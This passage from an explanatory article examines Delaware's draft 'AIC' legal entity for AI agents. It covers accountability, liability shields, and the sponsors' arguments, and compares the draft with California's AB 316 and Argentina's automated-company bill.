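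They also expect prosecutors to have trouble proving what an M-corp intended, because the evidence may be spread across millions of pages of machine reasoning, some of it in formats that humans can't read. Delaware's presumption of intent would help, because the prosecutor or regulator could start from what the agent did, and the AIC would have to search the logs for evidence of a different intent. But the presumption is part of Delaware's AIC statute and would not automatically apply to a company from the Marshall Islands.

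Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have a human whom the authorities can identify, who actually controls the company and who answers for its conduct. Blycha and colleagues point out that responsibility in company law already leads back to identifiable people. The AIC would only partly meet Hoel and Aguirre's demand. Its member representative is an identifiable human who accepts the authority of Delaware's courts, but the draft doesn't make that person answer for the agent, so the representative could be a junior employee who forwards the mail.

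Under a stricter rule, owners might pay someone to pose as the responsible human, and Hoel and Aguirre admit they have not worked out how to prevent this. Markovic notes that they are also arguing for one side. Their scenario depends on agents that can coordinate thousands of companies and on banks willing to serve them. Hoel and Aguirre suggest using anti-money-laundering standards to cut M-corps off from banks, which would again put banks among the addressees.

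Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law would stop a company from blaming its agent, but it may be less effective against an AIC's member, who would argue that the AIC ran the agent and should pay.

### The sponsors' reply

John Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership between the state and industry that is developing the AIC. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue for the draft in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. They say an AIC would give people a "defined target" for claims and make the agent's conduct visible and traceable. They expect that a ban would fail because companies would take agent-run businesses offshore, beyond the reach of any court. In a 2023 essay in *Science*, Nay argued that the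 law of several states does not clearly prevent an AI from running a company.

They also emphasise the limits of the trial. An AIC can't be a bank, it needs capital, officials can shut it down, and the shield protects only participants that follow the rules. Customers learn whom to complain to before they do business with an AIC. These rules are an improvement on an anonymous agent running on a rented server. The wholesalers in the example would know the logistics company's name, the AIC's registration number and the test's end date.

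But if the logistics company ran the agent itself, without an AIC, the wholesalers would still know whom to sue, and they could claim the whole $5 million from the company. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee behind the draft, said that nobody is clearly accountable when agents' transactions go wrong. He gave the example of Morgan Stanley letting AI agents use its stock-trading platforms, but a regulator with a question about those platforms would know to ask Morgan Stanley.

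The argument about offshore companies is stronger, but it applies to operators who want to hide, and they would probably not come to Delaware. To enter the sandbox, a company must disclose its past convictions and investigations, submit to the state's courts and open its records to an official. The trial would mostly attract firms that regulators can already find, and would give them a shield in exchange for better records and a promise to be able to stop the agent. Whether this exchange is good for the public depends largely on the unresolved question of the top-ups.

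On 26 October, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, requesting documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement in the plan. In an announcement distributed by Targeted News Service, Comer complained of a "lack of transparency". TechSpot reports that he warned of possible federal legislation to restrict state AI initiatives, and that Meyer's office was reviewing the letter.

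The complaint about transparency has some basis in the draft, which would exempt records that participants submit to the sandbox's officials from Delaware's freedom of information law. The officials could still share those records with other agencies and would have to publish a final report. Spotlight Delaware could not establish whether any large company had asked for the trial. In April, less than two months before the date on the draft, the billionaire Mark Cuban wrote on X that a state should let anyone form a company from an AI agent and a digital currency, and Meyer replied "On it!" with a link to the sandbox initiative.

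### Argentina's automated companies

Owners would be easier to find under the Delaware draft than under Argentina's bill for automated companies, which does not require owners to disclose who they are. In Delaware, the member's name would appear in the public certificate that creates the AIC, and the member would have to tell the registered agent within five days if the contact details changed. If an order went unanswered, the regulator would therefore know whom to contact next.

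Yuval Noah Harari objected to Javier Milei's plan that nobody could punish a company managed by an AI agent. The Delaware draft partly answers this objection, because an AIC must have capital, which a court can take. The draft's sponsors also point to the power to shut an AIC down. This power is a serious threat to a company with a valuable business, but the owner of a failed AIC could apply for another one or run the same agent through an ordinary company. The committee could refuse the new application, since applicants must disclose earlier sanctions. If Argentina's bill passed without requiring companies to disclose their owners, officials there might not notice they were dealing with the same person twice.
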